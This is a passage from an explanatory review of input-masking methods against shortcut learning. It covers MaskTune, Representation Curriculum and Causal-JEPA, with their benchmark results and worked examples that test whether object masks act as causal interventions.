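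In one test, a classifier had to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. A small blue square marked 99% of the low digits in training and 1% of the high ones. At test time, the square marked all the high digits and none of the low ones, so a classifier that used only the square would get nearly everything wrong. MaskTune scored 98.3%, and random masking scored 59.1%. On digits without squares, MaskTune scored 98.5% and random masking 91.0%.

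Two blue squares made the task harder. After one round of masking, MaskTune scored only 24.7% on the reversed test, presumably because the classifier switched to the other square. A second round raised the score to 97.0% when its masks were added to the first round's, but only to 30.7% when they replaced them. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues suggest running more rounds until the classifier can no longer fit its training data.

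The photograph experiments measured accuracy on the group of images each classifier handled worst. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, the task was to recognise hair colour, and fewer than 1% of the training images showed blond men. In Waterbirds, the background usually matches the kind of bird.

| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, MaskTune | Average, ordinary training | Average, MaskTune |
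|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 47.2% | 78.0% | 95.6% | 91.3% |
| Waterbirds | 80.8% | 86.4% | 94.0% | 93.0% |

MaskTune made these gains in invariance without labels for the groups. But it works only if the network learns the shortcut first. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues expect this because shortcuts are often simpler than the features we want, and they write that MaskTune hides the first clues the network finds, "whether they are spurious or not". If a classifier already recognises cows by their outline, MaskTune covers the outline and trains the classifier on the grass.

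In the earlier linear example, MaskTune would hide the strong feature A. Suppose we hide A completely and refit the model on the weak feature B alone, which is more drastic than MaskTune's single extra pass:

| Situation at test time | Squared error, ordinary model | Squared error, A hidden and model refitted |
|---|---|---|
| A is the shortcut and reverses | 2.39 | 0.50 |
| B is the shortcut and reverses | 0.39 | 2.50 |

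If both situations are equally likely, the average error rises from 1.39 to 1.50, whereas random masking at a rate of 0.5 lowers it to 1.22. Targeting the strongest feature therefore relies on that feature being the shortcut. In practice MaskTune reduces the risk, because one short pass leaves the network with much of what it had learned. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection with no planted shortcut, accuracy fell only from 78.9% to 78.2%.

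MaskTune also can't hide a cue that covers the whole image. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues give the example of a camera or medical device that slightly changes every pixel.

### Delaying the suspect signals

*Representation Curriculum*, like ChauffeurNet, relies on a person to identify the inputs a model may rely on too heavily, but it controls when the model sees them. In a shop's ranking system, these inputs are signals such as past clicks and sales, which depend on how prominently the shop previously displayed an item. The model first trains on content alone. The curriculum then adds these signals and penalises the model for moving away from what it learned about content.

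The paper compares this curriculum with random masking on a public collection of web searches. Of the 136 features, three describe users' past behaviour. The model adds up the outputs of 2,000 decision trees, and the curriculum hides those three features from the first 100 or 1,000 trees. Random masking gives each tree a random 80% of the features. Ranking quality ranges from 0 to 1, and "new pages" are those with no recorded reading time.

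| Training | Importance of the top behaviour feature | Quality, new pages | Quality, all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features throughout | 43,867 | 0.4049 | 0.4456 |
| Random masking | 37,345 | 0.4051 | 0.4451 |
| Curriculum, 100 trees | 10,025 | 0.4061 | 0.4447 |
| Curriculum, 1,000 trees | 4,667 | 0.4076 | 0.4441 |

The curriculum greatly reduced the model's reliance on past behaviour, but this hardly changed the rankings. Quality on new pages rose by less than 1%.

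The comparison also puts random masking at a disadvantage. A tree that gets 80% of the features misses all three behaviour features less than 1% of the time, so it can nearly always use at least one of them. Modality dropout, which would hide all three together, is the more natural method to compare against.

The effect was larger for film recommendations. A model trained on all signals had an AUC of 0.678, which fell to 0.580 when the viewing history was blanked out at test time. A model trained with the curriculum scored 0.664 with the history and 0.661 without it. This tests missing data, and the paper's main theorem likewise describes new items as ones whose history is zero. The theorem doesn't cover a history that has become misleading.

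Treating A as the history and B as the content makes the difference visible. Content alone gets a weight of 0.5, and the curriculum adds a penalty of $\mu(\beta_B-0.5)^2$ in the later stage. The squared errors are:

| Situation at test time | No masking | Masking at 0.5, rescaled | Curriculum, $\mu=1.2$ | Curriculum, very large $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both as in training | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
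| History missing | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| History reverses | 2.39 | 1.77 | 1.62 | 1.10 |

A strong penalty gives the best possible linear prediction when the history is missing. But the history keeps a weight of 0.4 however large $\mu$ becomes, so after a reversal the error is still more than twice the 0.50 that a model trained on content alone would have.

The paper reports that in a live test on a large shopping site, the curriculum increased the exposure and sales of new listings without changing the site's overall results.

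### Are object masks interventions?

Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-JEPA*, make the most ambitious argument for masking objects. Their network is a world model, which predicts how a scene will develop. A frozen encoder turns each video frame into a few lists of numbers, ideally one per object. During training, the program hides some objects throughout the recent past, except for one early glimpse that identifies them. The network must reconstruct the hidden objects from the others as well as predict the future. This is closer to masked pretraining than to input masking as defined here, because the targets are the objects themselves.

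Nam and colleagues describe each mask as an intervention on what the network can observe, and argue that it favours causal relationships. Their analysis makes four assumptions:

- An object's future depends on the past, and objects don't affect one another within the same instant.
- The same rule governs how scenes develop in every recording.
- Each list of numbers describes one object, and together they suffice for predicting motion.
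- A limited stretch of the past is enough to predict the future.

Under these assumptions, the best reconstruction of a hidden object provably uses its "influence neighborhood", the smallest set of other inputs that contains all the available information about it. A network that doesn't use this set can't reach the lowest possible error.

The theorem is about prediction, and the dashboard light shows why that differs from causation. Suppose a driver brakes 10% of the time and the light always comes on with the brakes. In the recordings, the probability of braking when the light is on is 100%. An intervention would switch the light on by hand, and the driver would still brake only 10% of the time. In symbols,

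$$p(\text{brake}\mid \text{light on})=1,\qquad p(\text{brake}\mid do(\text{light on}))=0.1.$$

Masking never produces the right-hand quantity, because it hides parts of the recordings without changing the relations between them. The light therefore remains a perfect predictor whenever it is visible. If the program hides the brake pedal, the light belongs in the pedal's influence neighbourhood.

Nam and colleagues say they don't claim to identify causes. They acknowledge that an influence neighbourhood may include inputs linked only by a hidden common cause, and that they haven't tested the idea on data with known causal structure. The assumption that one rule holds for every recording is also strong here, because shortcuts violate it.

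Their experiments do show that masking objects can improve prediction. The table gives accuracy for two encoders on questions about videos of colliding objects. Each encoder divides the scene into seven parts. One counterfactual question, for example, is what would have happened without one of the objects.

| Objects hidden in training | Counterfactual, VideoSAUR encoder | Counterfactual, SAVi encoder | All questions, VideoSAUR | All questions, SAVi |
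|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.7% | 41.1% | 82.8% | 77.3% |
| 1 | 49.7% | 43.1% | 84.0% | 78.4% |
| 2 | 50.3% | 60.2% | 84.6% | 83.9% |
| 3 | 63.6% | 43.8% | 87.6% | 79.0% |
| 4 | 68.8% | 34.1% | 89.4% | 73.3% |

Hiding four objects gave the best results with one encoder and the worst with the other. If masks worked as interventions on real objects, the choice of encoder should matter less. However, a poor encoder may not separate the objects well enough for the assumptions to hold.

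In a simulated task where a robot pushes a block into position, hiding one object during training raised the success rate from 76.0% to 88.7%. A much larger model that works on image patches reached 91.3% but took more than eight times as long to plan. Both benchmarks test the model in the kind of scene it trained on, so the gains show that the network learned how objects affect one another in such scenes. To test the causal argument, the researchers could train on scenes in which two objects always move together and then move only one of them.
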